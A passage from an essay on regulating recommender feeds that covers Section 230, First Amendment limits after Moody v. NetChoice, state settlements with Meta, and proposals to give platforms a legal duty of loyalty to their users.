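The companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). In August, a federal appeals court dismissed an appeal in which Meta had used Section 230 against the states' case (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026)). Design and content are harder to separate than the plaintiffs suggest. The effect of infinite scroll depends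 on what is in the feed, since an endless feed of blank videos would hook nobody. Ranking is even harder to separate from content, because it consists of choosing posts.

The First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, also matters most here. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to carry, and in what order, as expression that the amendment can protect. A law that set how much a reply counts in ranking would then resemble one that dictated a newspaper's front page. But the court did not decide whether the protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Oddly, this gives a company that admits to holding editorial views about its feed a stronger defence than one that says it only gives people what they click on.

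California restricts personalised feeds for minors. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges those restrictions as they apply to its own services, after an appeals court ruled that a company must itself take part in this kind of challenge.

Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the laws that states have proposed, and that settlements let officials get results they could not lawfully impose. The people who lose access to something under a settlement had no part in negotiating it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Jackson interviewed, doubts that users have any legal means of challenging the Meta settlement. She also worries that age checks will mean more surveillance of everyone, and that limits on sexual content could block material on reproductive health or LGBTQ+ identity. These objections apply more strongly to rules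 on content than to a rule that autoplay be off by default, which doesn't restrict what anyone can see.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and trustees also know more than the people they serve and could profit by misleading them. The law usually responds by imposing a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries" with similar obligations. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, have argued for a duty that would forbid companies from using data or designing products against the best interests of people who trust them.

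Unlike a list of banned designs, such a duty would cover methods that no legislator had thought of. Its effect would depend on how strict it was. If the laptop shop only had to avoid leaving its customer worse off, it would have to drop C but could still show B. If it had to put her first, it would have to show A. Its expected income would then fall from 3.6 to 0.9, and it would probably have to charge a fee or close.

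Lina Khan and David Pozen, two legal scholars, object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that an advertising business can't easily put users first when it depends on holding their attention. Doctors may have some conflicts of interest, but they don't usually earn more by keeping patients waiting. The objection counts most against a weak duty, which would let a company call itself loyal while earning money the same way as before. A strict duty would force the company to change how it earns money, so in practice it would ban some kinds of business.

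Enforcing the duty would require evidence about users' interests. A recommender has one advantage over a human adviser here, because its logs can record every option it considered and what it predicted about each. If the shop's system had estimated that A was worth 10 to the user and B only 7, a court could see that the shop knew A was the better laptop for her. A shop that estimated only her chance of buying would have no such record, so the duty would also have to require deployers to estimate what users gain.

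A court would then have to decide what the user's interests were. This is manageable for the laptop, since most buyers want a battery that lasts. For the woman watching woodworking clips at midnight, a loyal deployer might stop the feed, ask her whether to continue, or let it run. The right choice depends on what she would have said before she started watching, so the deployer could ask her beforehand and keep to her answer.
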